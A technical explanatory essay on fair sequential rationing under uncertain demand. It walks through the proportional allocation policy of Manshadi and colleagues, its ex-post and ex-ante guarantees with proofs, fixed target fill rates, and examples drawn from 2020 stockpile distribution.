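The agent's fill rate is therefore the smaller of 1 and sᵢ/(dᵢ + µᵢ₊₁). The planner recalculates the mean at each arrival, so the rule adapts to information from earlier demands. Sellers in revenue management use similar heuristics, planning as if future demand will equal its mean and replanning as sales come in.

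In the two-town example, Town 1 needs 4/3 and Town 2's expected need is 2/3, for a total of 2. Town 1's fill rate is 1/2, so it receives 2/3 of the supply. If the storm reaches Town 2, the planner expects no further demand and gives it the remaining 1/3, for a fill rate of 1/4. The lowest fill rate is 1/4 if the storm arrives and 1/2 if it turns away. The average is 3/8, the highest any policy can achieve.

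A small change in Town 1's need swings its optimal share between 50.2% and 100% of the supply, but barely changes its share under PPA. PPA gives the town 66.8% when it needs slightly more and 66.5% when it needs slightly less, and in both cases the expected lowest fill rate is within 0.001 of the optimum.

### The supply does not run out early

PPA hands agent i at most sᵢ·dᵢ/(dᵢ + µᵢ₊₁), so the planner keeps at least

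sᵢ₊₁ ≥ sᵢ·µᵢ₊₁/(dᵢ + µᵢ₊₁).

This is positive as long as the planner still expects any demand, so every agent with a need receives something.

The share left for a later agent may be tiny. If the current agent needs the whole supply and one later agent will need all of it with probability 1%, expected future demand is 0.01 of the supply. The current agent therefore receives 99%, and the later agent receives 1% if it turns out to need the supply.

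Rearranging the inequality gives µᵢ₊₁/sᵢ₊₁ ≤ (dᵢ + µᵢ₊₁)/sᵢ, which the proof below uses twice. Expected need per unit of remaining supply is the scarcity that the planner faces from that point on, so serving an agent under PPA never raises scarcity. It rises only when the planner learns that demand is higher than expected.

### A lower bound at every stop

Theorem 2 of the paper states that PPA's ex-post guarantee is at least as high as the limit in Theorem 1. The whole payoff comes at the end of the sequence, so the proof has to show what the planner can still expect from any position along the way. A position consists of the remaining supply sᵢ, the expected remaining demand µᵢ and the lowest fill rate so far, fᵢ, which starts at 1. The proof replaces fᵢ with a capped version,

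βᵢ = min( fᵢ, (n + 1)/(nµ) ).

Let m = n + 1 − i be the number of agents still to come, including agent i, and let cₘ = m/(2(m + 1)). The values of cₘ for m = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 0, 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and 2/5, and they rise towards 1/2. Manshadi and colleagues prove that under PPA, whatever the earlier demands were,

E[ final minimum | d₁, …, dᵢ₋₁ ] ≥ βᵢ(1 − cₘ·βᵢµᵢ/sᵢ).

The theorem follows by setting i = 1, where the supply is 1 and expected demand is µ. If µ is at most (n + 1)/n, the cap has no effect, β₁ is 1, and the bound is 1 − nµ/(2(n + 1)). If µ is larger, β₁ is (n + 1)/(nµ) and the bound is half of β₁, or (n + 1)/(2nµ). These bounds equal the highest scores that Theorem 1 allows. Dividing them by min(1, 1/µ) gives the limit in all three ranges of µ.

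The cap makes the bound as strong as possible, because β(1 − cₙµβ) is a parabola in β with its peak at (n + 1)/(nµ). Without the cap, β₁ would always be 1. With four agents, the bound would then be 0.2 at µ = 2, where the true figure is 0.3125, and it would be negative at µ = 3.

The argument works for any cap, so a planner can also use the bound partway along a route. Suppose a truck has two sites left, 0.3 of its supply, an expected remaining demand of 0.6, and a lowest fill rate so far of 0.6. The parabola for this position peaks at 0.75, which is above 0.6, so no cap is necessary. The expected final minimum is at least 0.6 × (1 − 1/3 × 0.6 × 2) = 0.36.

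### The induction

The proof works backwards from the last agent. After that agent, m and c₀ are both 0, so the bound only requires the final minimum to be at least its capped version, which is true.

Now assume that the bound holds once agent i has been and gone, when m − 1 agents remain. Write s and β for the supply and the capped minimum when agent i arrives. Once the planner sees dᵢ, the expected remaining need, including agent i's own, is z = dᵢ + µᵢ₊₁. It is enough to show that for every possible dᵢ,

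E[ final minimum | d₁, …, dᵢ ] ≥ β(1 − cₘ·βz/s).

The right-hand side is linear in z, and the mean of z before agent i arrives is µᵢ, so averaging both sides over dᵢ gives the bound for agent i. A nonlinear bound might be tighter for some values of z, but its average would depend on more than the mean of z.

Let t = βz/s. This is the supply needed to meet a fraction β of all expected remaining need, divided by the supply the planner has.

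#### Enough supply (t ≤ 1)

PPA gives agent i a fill rate of 1 or s/z, whichever is smaller. Both are at least β, so the capped minimum stays at β. Expected need per unit of supply is at most z/s afterwards, as shown above. Applying the bound for m − 1 agents gives

E[ final minimum | d₁, …, dᵢ ] ≥ β(1 − cₘ₋₁·t) ≥ β(1 − cₘ·t),

where the last step holds because cₘ₋₁ is smaller than cₘ.

The same argument applies to an agent with no demand, for any t. Such an agent takes nothing and has a fill rate of 1, so the supply and the minimum don't change.

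#### Too little supply (t > 1)

Agent i's fill rate is now s/z, which is below β, so the capped minimum falls to s/z. Expected need per unit of supply becomes exactly z/s. (If the planner expects no later demand, agent i simply takes everything, and the bound below still holds.) The two quantities multiply to 1 in the bound for m − 1 agents, which leaves

E[ final minimum | d₁, …, dᵢ ] ≥ (s/z)(1 − cₘ₋₁) = β(m + 1)/(2mt).

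This has to be at least β(1 − cₘ·t). The difference between the two is a square times a positive number:

β(m + 1)/(2mt) − β(1 − cₘ·t) = βm/(2(m + 1)t) × ( t − (m + 1)/m )².

It is never negative, which completes the induction and the proof.

### Where the bound is exact

The square is zero only at t = (m + 1)/m, and the argument for the case of enough supply is tight only at t = 0. The planner therefore does as badly as the bound allows only if each arrival reveals either that nobody needs anything from this point on, or that the expected remaining need is exactly (m + 1)/m times what the supply could cover at a fill rate of β. In the second case the expected final minimum is β/2. With four, three, two and one agents left, the critical values of t are 5/4, 4/3, 3/2 and 2.

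The hard distributions behind Theorem 1 have this pattern. In the example from the over-demanded range, there are four agents, µ = 2, and each agent that the sequence reaches needs 0.8. The table shows how PPA proceeds for as long as the sequence continues.

| Agent asking | Supply left | Expected remaining need, including this agent's | β on arrival | t | Fill rate under PPA | Expected final minimum |
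|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.625 | 5/4 | 0.5 | 0.3125 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 4/3 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.375 | 3/2 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The planner hands out 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Since the sequence is equally likely to stop after any agent, the expected lowest fill rate is the average of the four fill rates, 0.3125, which is the limit.

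When supply is under-demanded, t can be 0 from the start, because in one scenario nobody needs anything. With four agents and µ = 1, that scenario has probability 1/5. Otherwise, agent 1's request raises the expected total to 5/4, and t is again 5/4. Manshadi and colleagues describe their induction as building a worst-case distribution step by step, and the values of t are those steps.

PPA does better than the bound for most demand distributions. If one agent is left and the supply is just enough to give it a fill rate of β, the final minimum is at least β, while the bound is 3β/4.

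### What the planner needs to know

At each stop, PPA uses one number about the future, the expected total of all later demands. The planner need not know how that total divides among agents, how much it varies, or who will arrive next. The rule does not include µ or the cap on β, which Manshadi and colleagues use only to analyse it. The number of steps grows in proportion to n, even when demands are correlated.

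If demands are independent, the expected total is the sum of the average demands at the sites still to visit. Gao and colleagues use this version of PPA for a food truck, and a driver could apply it with a list of averages and a pocket calculator. If demands are correlated, the averages have to be conditional on earlier agents' demands.

In a 2021 conference version of the paper, Manshadi and colleagues illustrate the practical difference between the dynamic program and PPA with forecasts that the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation published on 1 April 2020. For each state, the institute gave the mean and the 5th and 95th percentiles of the peak shortage of intensive care beds, but no joint distribution. This is too little information to run the dynamic program, but PPA needs only the means.

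Manshadi and colleagues sort the states into four groups by expected peak date, with mean shortages of 15,366, 2,193, 9,719 and 3,831 beds. Suppose the supply is about 15,550 beds, half the sum of these means, and the first group turns out to need 20,000.

| Planner's view of later groups | Expected later need | First group's fill rate |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast unchanged (demands independent) | 15,743 | 0.44 |
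| Forecast revised (correlation of 0.5 between groups) | about 20,000 | 0.39 |

The revised row uses the paper's standard deviations and its assumption of normally distributed demand. If the groups' demands are correlated and the planner keeps using the old means, the first group receives about 930 units too many. The planner can avoid this without modelling the correlation if the forecaster models it, and the institute updated its forecasts frequently.

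If no published forecast is available, the planner can run a demand model forward many times from the demands seen so far and average the later totals. The standard error of that average is the standard deviation of the later total divided by the square root of the number of runs, so a standard deviation of 0.5 and 400 runs give a standard error of 0.025.

Some models generate only complete demand sequences, and none of these will match the observed demands exactly. In their epidemic simulation with four locations, Manshadi and colleagues handled this by generating 1,000 sequences, picking the ten whose early demands were closest to the observed ones, and averaging the later demands of those ten. They used a million sequences for the dynamic program.

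An error in the estimate changes the fill rate by a smaller proportion, because the rest of the denominator is the agent's own demand, which the planner knows exactly. If the planner overestimates Town 2's average need by 20%, Town 1's fill rate drops from 0.50 to 0.47. Theorem 2 assumes correct means and truthful demands.

### Never raising the fill rate

PPA raises the fill rate when the planner learns that demand is lower than expected, and this can waste supply. Suppose agent 1 is certain to need the whole supply. Agent 2 needs 0.25 or 0.75 of it, and agent 3 needs all or none of it, each with probability 1/2 and independently of the other. PPA gives agent 1 a fill rate of 1/2. If agent 2 turns out to need only 0.25, PPA gives it a fill rate of 2/3. The higher rate cannot improve the minimum fill rate, which is already 1/2, and it leaves less for agent 3.

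Manshadi and colleagues consider a variant that never pays more than the lowest fill rate so far:

xᵢ = min( fᵢ·dᵢ, sᵢ·dᵢ/(dᵢ + µᵢ₊₁) ).

| Agent 2's need | Agent 3's need | Lowest fill rate under PPA | Lowest fill rate under the variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.375 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Average | | 0.358 | 0.369 |

The variant does at least as well as PPA on every sequence of demands. Suppose that, when some agent arrives, the variant has at least as much supply left and at least as high a minimum as PPA. If PPA meets the agent's demand in full, the variant gives no more, so it keeps at least as much supply. Otherwise, PPA keeps the fraction µᵢ₊₁/(dᵢ + µᵢ₊₁) of its supply, and the variant keeps at least that fraction of a supply that is no smaller. The variant's new minimum is either its old one or its supply divided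 by expected remaining need, and neither is below PPA's new minimum. The comparison therefore still holds when the next agent arrives.

The variant's guarantee is thus at least as high as PPA's, and by Theorem 1 it cannot be higher, so the two are equal. The variant also has the same threshold form as the optimal online policy for independent demands. Its threshold, sᵢ/fᵢ − µᵢ₊₁, depends on later demand only through its mean, whereas the optimal policy's depends on the whole distribution.

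The variant's drawback is that fill rates can only fall along the sequence, so the last agent with a positive demand is always the worst off, perhaps tied with others. In the example, agent 2's expected fill rate is 0.53 under PPA and 0.45 under the variant, while agent 1's is 0.5 under both, so the ex-ante score falls from 0.5 to 0.45. Manshadi and colleagues therefore prefer PPA, which, unlike the variant, also has the best possible ex-ante guarantee. The variant is the better choice for a one-off emergency in which only the ex-post score matters.

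### What "optimal" means

PPA is optimal in the sense that, for every µ and n, no policy has a higher guarantee. Ma and colleagues describe this guarantee as the best possible ratio under worst-case correlated demands. Another policy may do much better on a particular distribution.

Suppose agent 1 needs the whole supply for certain, and agent 2 needs 200 times the supply with probability 1% and otherwise nothing. Scarcity is 3, and expected future demand is twice the supply when agent 1 arrives, so PPA gives agent 1 only a third of the supply. In 99% of cases the other two thirds go unused. PPA's expected lowest fill rate is 0.33, compared with 0.99 for a planner who gives agent 1 everything.

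The problem comes from relying on the mean, which is the same for a 1% chance of needing 200 as for a certain need of 2. If agent 2 were certain to need 2, a fill rate of one third would be exactly right. PPA still meets its guarantee here, since it achieves 0.99 of the 1/3 benchmark and the guarantee for two agents is 0.75.

The gap widens as agent 2's need becomes larger and rarer with its mean fixed at µ − 1. In the limit, PPA's score tends to 1/µ and the best score tends to 1. PPA therefore cannot guarantee any fixed share of what the optimal online policy would achieve on the same distribution.

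The optimal online policy has the same guarantee as PPA, because it scores at least as much as PPA on every distribution and the limit in Theorem 1 applies to it too. In the conference version, Manshadi and colleagues point out that Theorem 1 alone does not show whether even the optimal online policy can reach the limit. Theorem 2 implies that it can, without requiring a solution to the dynamic program. Solving the program cannot raise the guarantee, though it can raise the score on a given distribution, by a great deal in the example above and by very little in their epidemic simulations.

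## What limits ex-ante fairness, and can one policy reach both limits?

The optimal online policy and the variant of PPA that never raises the fill rate both match PPA's ex-post guarantee. The ex-ante score separates the three. In Theorem 4, Manshadi and colleagues prove that no policy can guarantee an ex-ante ratio above

- 1 − µ/4 when µ is below 1,
- µ(1 − µ/4) when µ is at least 1 but below 2,
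- 1 when µ is 2 or more,

and that PPA guarantees this much for every µ. The number of agents does not appear in the formula, and for a single agent it coincides with the ex-post limit.

| Scarcity µ | Ex-ante limit, any number of agents | Ex-post limit, two agents | Ex-post limit, very many agents | Ex-ante score that PPA guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.833 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.667 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
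| 1.5 | 0.938 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.333 |

As with the ex-post limit, the ratio is lowest at µ = 1, but the score in the last column keeps falling as supply gets scarcer.

### A need for twice the supply, or for nothing

For µ below 2, the worst-case distribution has two outcomes. With probability µ/2 the agents need 2 in total, split among them in fixed proportions, and otherwise they need nothing, so expected total demand is µ. When there is demand, the supply covers half of it, so at least one agent has an expected fill rate of at most 1/2. That agent's overall expected fill rate is at most 1 − µ/2 + µ/4 = 1 − µ/4. At µ = 1, the agents need twice the supply half the time, and the limit is 3/4.

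If all demand falls in a share P of cases, total demand in those cases is µ/P and the score is 1 − P + P²/µ. Raising P leaves fewer cases in which everyone scores 1, but it also reduces demand in the remaining cases. The score is lowest at P = µ/2, where total demand is 2. Once µ exceeds 2, that P would exceed 1, so the score is lowest when demand is certain to be µ. The limit is then 1, because variation in demand can no longer lower the score.

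The proportions are fixed here, so the planner can infer the remaining requests from the first one and do as well as an allocator with hindsight. At µ = 1, even perfect forecasts would allow a guarantee of only 3/4 on either score. Without forecasts, the planner can still guarantee 3/4 ex ante, but little more than 1/2 ex post when there are many agents. In the worst case, then, not knowing future demand lowers only the ex-post guarantee. On other distributions, forecasts can raise the ex-ante score a great deal, as the comparison with the prophet showed.

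### Why the number of agents drops out

To show that more agents cannot lower the limit, Manshadi and colleagues consider a planner who sets aside a reserve of eᵢ/µ for each agent i before anyone arrives, where eᵢ is the agent's expected demand. Each agent then faces a one-agent problem, unaffected by other agents' demand, in which expected demand is µ times the reserve.

The one-agent problem has a short solution. Let R be the agent's demand divided by its reserve, so that R averages µ and the fill rate is min(1, 1/R). This is never below the function

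h(R) = 1 − R/4 for R below 2, and 1/R for R of 2 or more.

This is obvious for R up to 1. Between 1 and 2, the difference is 1/R − 1 + R/4 = (R − 2)²/(4R), which is never negative. The straight part of h touches the curve 1/R at R = 2 with the same slope, so h is convex. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least its value at the average, so the expected fill rate is at least h(µ), shown in the last column of the table.

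Having more agents cannot raise the limit either, because demands can be perfectly correlated. Suppose total demand is D and agent i always needs a fixed share wᵢ of it. The sum of the agents' fill rates, weighted by wᵢ, is the total allocation divided by D, which is at most min(1, 1/D). At least one agent's expected fill rate is therefore at most the average of min(1, 1/D), which is what a single agent with demand D would get.

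Fixed reserves thus reach the ex-ante limit on their own, and the planner needs only a list of average demands, but they can do poorly ex post. Suppose one of ten agents, each equally likely, will need the whole supply and the other nine will need nothing. Fixed reserves give that agent 0.1 and leave the other 0.9 unused. Every agent has an expected fill rate of 0.91, yet the lowest fill rate is always 0.1. Under PPA, the planner expects no further demand once somebody asks, so that agent gets everything, and both the expected and lowest fill rates are 1.

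### Why PPA reaches the limit

PPA does not keep the agents' supplies apart, so its proof has to control what earlier agents leave behind. Let

Rᵢ = (dᵢ + µᵢ₊₁)/sᵢ

be the expected remaining need per unit of supply, measured just after agent i states its demand. Under PPA, agent i's fill rate is min(1, 1/Rᵢ), or 1 if it needs nothing. If the average of Rᵢ is at most µ for every agent, the argument for a single agent applies to each of them.

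For the first agent, the average of R₁ is exactly µ. For later ones, recall that serving an agent under PPA never raises scarcity, so µᵢ₊₁/sᵢ₊₁ is at most Rᵢ. The next demand may be higher or lower than expected, but averaged over its possible values, Rᵢ₊₁ equals µᵢ₊₁/sᵢ₊₁. Hence

E[Rᵢ₊₁] = E[µᵢ₊₁/sᵢ₊₁] ≤ E[Rᵢ] ≤ µ.

In the proof of this step (Claim 6 in the preprint by Manshadi and colleagues), both inequality signs are printed as ≥. They should be ≤, as in the statement of the claim. The conference version has the same error.

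The rest takes one line. Since h is convex and decreasing,

E[fill rate of agent i] ≥ E[h(Rᵢ)] ≥ h(E[Rᵢ]) ≥ h(µ).

Dividing by min(1, 1/µ) gives the limit in Theorem 4. Here the planner's history matters only through one average, whereas the ex-post proof had to keep track of the lowest fill rate so far. Every agent gets the same lower bound, regardless of its place in the order.

The four-agent storm with µ = 2, where each agent that the storm reaches needs 0.8, shows the averages at work.

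| Agent | Chance of being reached | Rᵢ if reached | Average Rᵢ | Fill rate if reached | Expected fill rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 2.67 | 2 | 0.375 | 0.531 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 4 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 8 | 2 | 0.125 | 0.781 |

PPA reaches both limits on this one distribution, with an ex-post score of 0.3125 and an ex-ante score of 0.5. Scarcity quadruples if the storm keeps going, but the paths on which it stops bring the average back to 2.

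The last two columns move in opposite directions because agents who often need nothing look well served on the ex-ante score. *Promoting Fair Online Resource Allocation with Indivisible Units* (2026) objects to the ex-ante fill-rate score on similar grounds. In its example, two groups have the same expected demand, but one receives nothing. The paper argues for dividing expected allocation by expected demand, which shows the difference. Ma and colleagues also call that ratio a reasonable objective for repeated allocation, since supply-chain distributors measure the fill rate as the share of a vendor's total demand that they serve.

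Theorem 4 does not hold for the demand-weighted score. Suppose an agent needs 100 times the supply with probability 1% and otherwise nothing, so that µ is 1. Its expected fill rate is above 0.99, but it receives at most 1% of its expected demand. As the need becomes larger and rarer with µ still 1, that share falls towards zero, even for an allocator with hindsight. No policy can guarantee any fixed fraction of the deterministic benchmark on this score, so guarantees need a different denominator, such as the upper bound that Ma and colleagues compute.

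### What the optimal online policy gives up

Manshadi and colleagues use a two-town case, their Example 1, to show that maximising the ex-post score can lower the ex-ante one. In the conference version, they describe it as a slightly perturbed member of the worst-case family behind the ex-post limit. The table adds ex-ante scores to the earlier comparison, in which Town 1 needs 4/3 plus or minus 1% of the supply, and Town 2 needs 4/3 or nothing with equal odds.

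| Town 1's need | Policy | Share given to Town 1 | Ex-post score | Ex-ante score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/3 + 0.01 | Optimal online | 0.502 | 0.3736 | 0.374 |
| 4/3 + 0.01 | PPA | 0.668 | 0.3731 | 0.498 |
| 4/3 − 0.01 | Optimal online | 1 | 0.3778 | 0.500 |
| 4/3 − 0.01 | PPA | 0.665 | 0.3769 | 0.503 |

The two policies have almost the same ex-post score in both cases. When Town 1 needs slightly more, PPA's ex-ante score is about 1/2 and the optimal online policy's is about 3/8.

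Once Town 1 has the higher fill rate, another unit of supply raises its fill rate by 1/d₁, which raises the minimum only if the storm turns away. It also lowers Town 2's fill rate by 1/d₂, which lowers the minimum only if the storm arrives. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the planner should stop at equal fill rates if d₁ is larger than d₂ and give Town 1 everything if d₁ is smaller. Near d₁ = d₂ the two options are worth almost the same, so a negligible change in demand can double Town 1's share.

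The ex-ante loss grows with the number of towns. Suppose the storm is equally likely to stop after any of n towns, and each town's need is slightly smaller than the previous one's. The planner would like to favour later towns, but the lowest fill rate cannot rise as the storm reaches more towns, so the best ex-post policy gives every town the same fill rate, almost exactly (n + 1)/(2nµ). Town 1 always needs help, so this is also its expected fill rate and the policy's ex-ante score. When µ is at least (n + 1)/n, the resulting ratio is (n + 1)/(2n), the ex-post limit. The same perturbation works for lower µ. Since an ex-ante score is never below the ex-post score, the optimal online policy's ex-ante guarantee equals its ex-post guarantee.

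With µ = 2 and very many agents, the guarantees compare as follows.

| Policy | Ex-post guarantee | Ex-ante guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| PPA | 1/2 | 1 |
| Optimal online policy | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| PPA variant that never raises the fill rate | 1/2 | At most 0.9 |
| Fixed reserves in proportion to expected demand | 0 | 1 |

The figure for the variant comes from the earlier three-agent example, where µ is 2 and the variant's ex-ante score is 0.45 against a benchmark of 0.5. The figure for fixed reserves comes from the case where one randomly chosen agent has all the demand and the ex-post ratio is 1/n.

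### When no policy is best on both scores

PPA reaches both limits, but for some distributions no policy, including PPA, is best for both ex-post and ex-ante fairness. Suppose that, with equal probability, agent 1 needs 1 and agent 2 needs 10, or the reverse. The planner learns which case it is as soon as agent 1 arrives.

The ex-ante optimum gives everything to whichever agent needs 1. Each agent then has an expected fill rate of 1/2, and any other rule lowers the sum of the two fill rates. But one of the agents gets nothing in each case, so the ex-post score is 0. PPA gives both agents 1/11 of their need in both cases, so it scores 1/11 on both measures. That is the best possible ex-post score but less than a fifth of the best ex-ante score.

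At µ = 11, PPA guarantees a score of 1/11 ex ante and three quarters of that ex post. It only just meets the ex-ante guarantee here. The two guarantees are compatible because each is a lower bound for the worst distribution. A planner who knows the distribution and cares mainly about one score can often raise it well above its guarantee by accepting a lower score on the other.

### Lotteries over whole goods

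Manshadi and colleagues describe PPA as achieving the best of both worlds. *Best of Both Worlds* (Freeman, Shah and Vaish, 2020) studies a different problem, dividing indivisible goods among agents whose values for each good the planner knows. Its standard is envy-freeness, under which no agent prefers another's goods to its own. If two agents want the same single good, no allocation is envy-free because one must go without. The usual relaxation is envy-freeness up to one good, under which any envy disappears when one good is removed from the envied agent's bundle.

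They ask whether a lottery over allocations can be exactly envy-free before the draw while every allocation it might produce is envy-free up to one good. Letting agents pick in turn, in a random order, does not guarantee this. In their example with three agents and three goods, one agent prefers another's chances to its own when chances are averaged over the six possible orders.

Their solution works in rounds. In each round, every agent "eats" its favourite remaining good at the same speed, moving to the next favourite when a good runs out, until it has eaten one good's worth. The planner then uses the fractions eaten as probabilities in a lottery that gives each agent one whole good, and starts the next round with what remains. In the last round, some agents may get nothing. Before the draw, no agent envies another, because each always ate its favourite remaining good. After the draw, no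 agent prefers a leftover good to the one it just received. Its first good is therefore worth at least as much to it as a rival's second, its second at least as much as the rival's third, and so on, so only the rival's first good can cause envy.

The lottery is the only source of randomness in that problem. The planner uses it because the goods cannot be divided. If they could be, handing out the fractions themselves would be envy-free with certainty. In sequential rationing the good is divisible, PPA never randomises, and the uncertainty comes from the demands. Aziz, Freeman and colleagues draw the same distinction in *Best of Both Worlds*, a later version that merges the paper with a follow-up by Haris Aziz, when they contrast their work with a 2002 study by Gajdos and Tallon in which the randomness comes from nature.

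"Ex post" is also a stronger requirement for lotteries, because the property must hold in every allocation the planner might draw. In rationing, the ex-post score is an average over outcomes. But the property required of lotteries is weaker. A coin toss for a single good is envy-free up to one good whoever wins, yet the same toss scores 0 ex post when measured in fill rates.

The two kinds of fairness become incompatible when Freeman and colleagues also require efficiency. Suppose agent 1 values two goods at 1 and 2, and agent 2 values them at 1 and 3. An allocation is envy-free up to one good only if each agent gets one good, so there are two such allocations. If agent 1 gets the more valuable good, the agents could share it in a way that leaves one better off and neither worse off. The only efficient option is therefore to give agent 1 the good it values at 1, so no lottery can give agent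 1 its proportional share of 1.5, half its total value, even on average.

Planners who ration whole units to people with uncertain needs face both obstacles. For this case, *Promoting Fair Online Resource Allocation with Indivisible Units* gives a two-group example in which no policy can guarantee both groups any positive fraction of their demand ex post.

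## How much is lost if the fill rate is fixed in advance?

PPA recalculates the fill rate at every arrival, so a planner using it cannot tell agents beforehand what share of their need they will get. Some planners have to commit in advance, and Manshadi and colleagues mention transparency and legal restrictions as reasons. In the spring of 2020, Washington state's liaison to the federal government complained that the states did not know how federal officials were deciding who got supplies. A published rule also shields officials from pressure. Nicole Lurie, who ran the preparedness office at HHS under President Obama, told ProPublica that a governor who makes enough noise gets attention.

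### The formula of March 2020

Manshadi and colleagues studied fixed fill rates partly because, by their account, the stockpile's first formula gave each state a fixed percentage of its estimated need. Other accounts describe a rule based on population. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned to Respond Effectively* (2023), the stockpile mainly responded to approved requests in January and February. When requests became too numerous in early March, its managers switched to a plan based on their influenza plan, which divides supplies by population. They sent out most of the pandemic stock in three shipments between 11 and 24 March. ContagionLive's *Strategic National Stockpile Failures* reports, citing HHS staff, that the first two shipments were based on the 2010 census rather than the states' requests.

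If the planner fixes a percentage of actual need, the amount supplied grows with the need, whereas a share by population or a percentage of need estimated beforehand is a fixed amount.

Using a single fill rate can greatly change how much each recipient gets. By the second half of March, Florida, New Jersey and Oregon had requested a total of 3.48 million masks and received 305,000. At a single fill rate, each state would have received 8.8% of its request. Florida's shipment would have dropped from 180,000 masks to about 16,000, and New Jersey's would have risen from 85,000 to about 254,000. That would have been fairer only if the requests reflected real need.

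### Two ways to commit

Manshadi and colleagues call a policy non-adaptive if the planner announces a rule xᵢ(dᵢ) for each agent before the first arrival. An agent's allocation then depends on its own demand but not on anyone else's, except that an agent gets whatever is left if the rule asks for more than the remaining supply. They analyse two simple kinds:

- Under a fixed-allocation policy, the planner sets an amount for each agent.
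- Under a target-fill-rate policy, the planner sets one number τ between 0 and 1 and gives each agent min(τdᵢ, sᵢ).

First come, first served is the target-fill-rate policy with τ = 1. If the planner knew total demand D, the target min(1, 1/D) would be optimal, so a fixed target falls short of the optimum only when demand is uncertain.

A three-agent example from the paper shows what the planner gives up by ignoring earlier demands. Agent 1 needs a tiny amount, agent 2 needs the whole supply, and agent 3 needs either the whole supply or nothing, with equal odds. Agent 1's need differs slightly between the two cases, so the planner can infer agent 3's need from it.

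A planner who uses PPA learns from agent 1 which case holds, and so knows the remaining demand exactly. If agent 3 will need the supply, agents 2 and 3 get half each. Otherwise, agent 2 gets everything. The lowest fill rate is 1/2 in the first case and 1 in the second, for an average of 3/4, which is also the hindsight optimum.

With a fixed target τ, agent 2 receives τ in both cases. The lowest fill rate is τ if agent 3 needs nothing, and the smaller of τ and 1 − τ if agent 3 needs the whole supply. The average over the two cases is at most 1/2, and every target from 1/2 to 1 achieves it. No other non-adaptive policy does better, because agent 2's demand is the same in both cases.

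### The guarantee for the best target

Theorem 3 of the paper covers a planner who knows the distribution of total demand and picks the best target for it. For any number of agents above one, this planner's ex-post guarantee is

max(1, µ) / ( µ + √(µ² + 1) ).

The expected lowest fill rate is at least 1/(µ + √(µ² + 1)), and no higher value holds for every distribution. The table compares this guarantee with PPA's, which is the highest any policy can achieve.

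| Scarcity µ | Score the best target guarantees | As a ratio to the deterministic benchmark | PPA, two agents | PPA, four agents | PPA, very many agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.833 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.414 | 0.414 | 0.667 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.303 | 0.454 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.236 | 0.472 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.099 | 0.495 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.5 |

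With two agents, adapting raises the guarantee by between 0.2 and 0.3 in every row. With very many agents, the advantage peaks at 0.134 when µ ≈ 0.58 and almost disappears when supply is very scarce. The best target's guarantee tends to 1/2 as µ grows, and PPA's is already 1/2.

These are worst cases, and PPA does not beat a fixed target on every distribution. In the earlier example with a 1% chance of extreme need, PPA scores 0.33, while a fixed target of 1 scores 0.99. A fixed target also does well when total demand varies little.

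### A target is like a price

A target of τ succeeds if τD is at most 1, in which case everyone with a need gets the fill rate τ. The score is therefore at least

τ × P(D ≤ 1/τ).

A higher target fill rate gives more when it is met but is met less often. Manshadi and colleagues noticed that a seller with one item and one buyer faces the same tradeoff. If the buyer's value is v and the seller sets a price of τ, the buyer accepts when v is at least τ, so the expected revenue is τ × P(v ≥ τ). The two problems are equivalent when v = 1/D.

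| Rationing | Pricing |
|---|---|
| Target fill rate τ | Price |
| 1/D, inverse total demand | The buyer's value |
| Chance that supply is sufficient | Chance of a sale |
| τ times that chance | Expected revenue |
| Average total demand µ | Average of 1/value |

In the pricing problem, rationing caps the price at 1, because no fill rate can exceed 1, and fixes the average of 1/v at µ. The worst case is the distribution of values that gives the seller the least revenue at the best price.

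Economists who study pricing use a standard example for this, the equal-revenue distribution, in which the buyer's value is at least v with probability 1/v for every v from 1 upwards. A price of 1 always sells, a price of 2 sells half the time and a price of 4 sells a quarter of the time, so each earns 1 on average. Every other price above 1 also earns 1 on average, so knowing the distribution doesn't help the seller choose among them.

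Hartline (2026), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, uses a version with values from δ to h. The buyer has value h with probability δ/h, and every price from δ to h earns δ on average. In his example h is e times δ, so the buyer's average value is 2δ and the seller collects only half of that on average.

#### Why every target must score the same

Two claims determine the worst distribution for rationing. The first is that every target between the lowest useful one and 1 must have the same score. Suppose some target τ′ scores less than the best one. Nature can then slightly lower demand in every case where total demand is just below 1/τ′. This raises the scores of a few targets near τ′, but they stay below the best score if the change is small. Average demand is now below µ, but Nature can restore it by scaling up all demands, which raises no target's score. The worst distribution therefore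 has no such target τ′.

The second claim is that total demand is never strictly between 0 and 1. Supply fully covers any total up to 1, so a total of 0.7 does no more harm than a total of 0 but uses up average demand. Nature does at least as well by moving such totals to 0 and again scaling up the rest.

A short calculation confirms both claims and gives the formula. Let B be the highest value of τ × P(D ≤ 1/τ) over all targets. Then P(D ≤ t) is at most Bt for every t ≥ 1, and at most B for t below 1. The mean of D is the integral of P(D > t) over all t, so

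µ ≥ (1 − B) + ∫ (1 − Bt) dt = (1/B − B)/2,

where the integral runs from t = 1 to t = 1/B. Solving for B gives B ≥ 1/(µ + √(µ² + 1)). The two sides are equal only if P(D ≤ t) is exactly B below 1 and exactly Bt from 1 to 1/B. The first condition is the second claim, and the second condition is the first claim.

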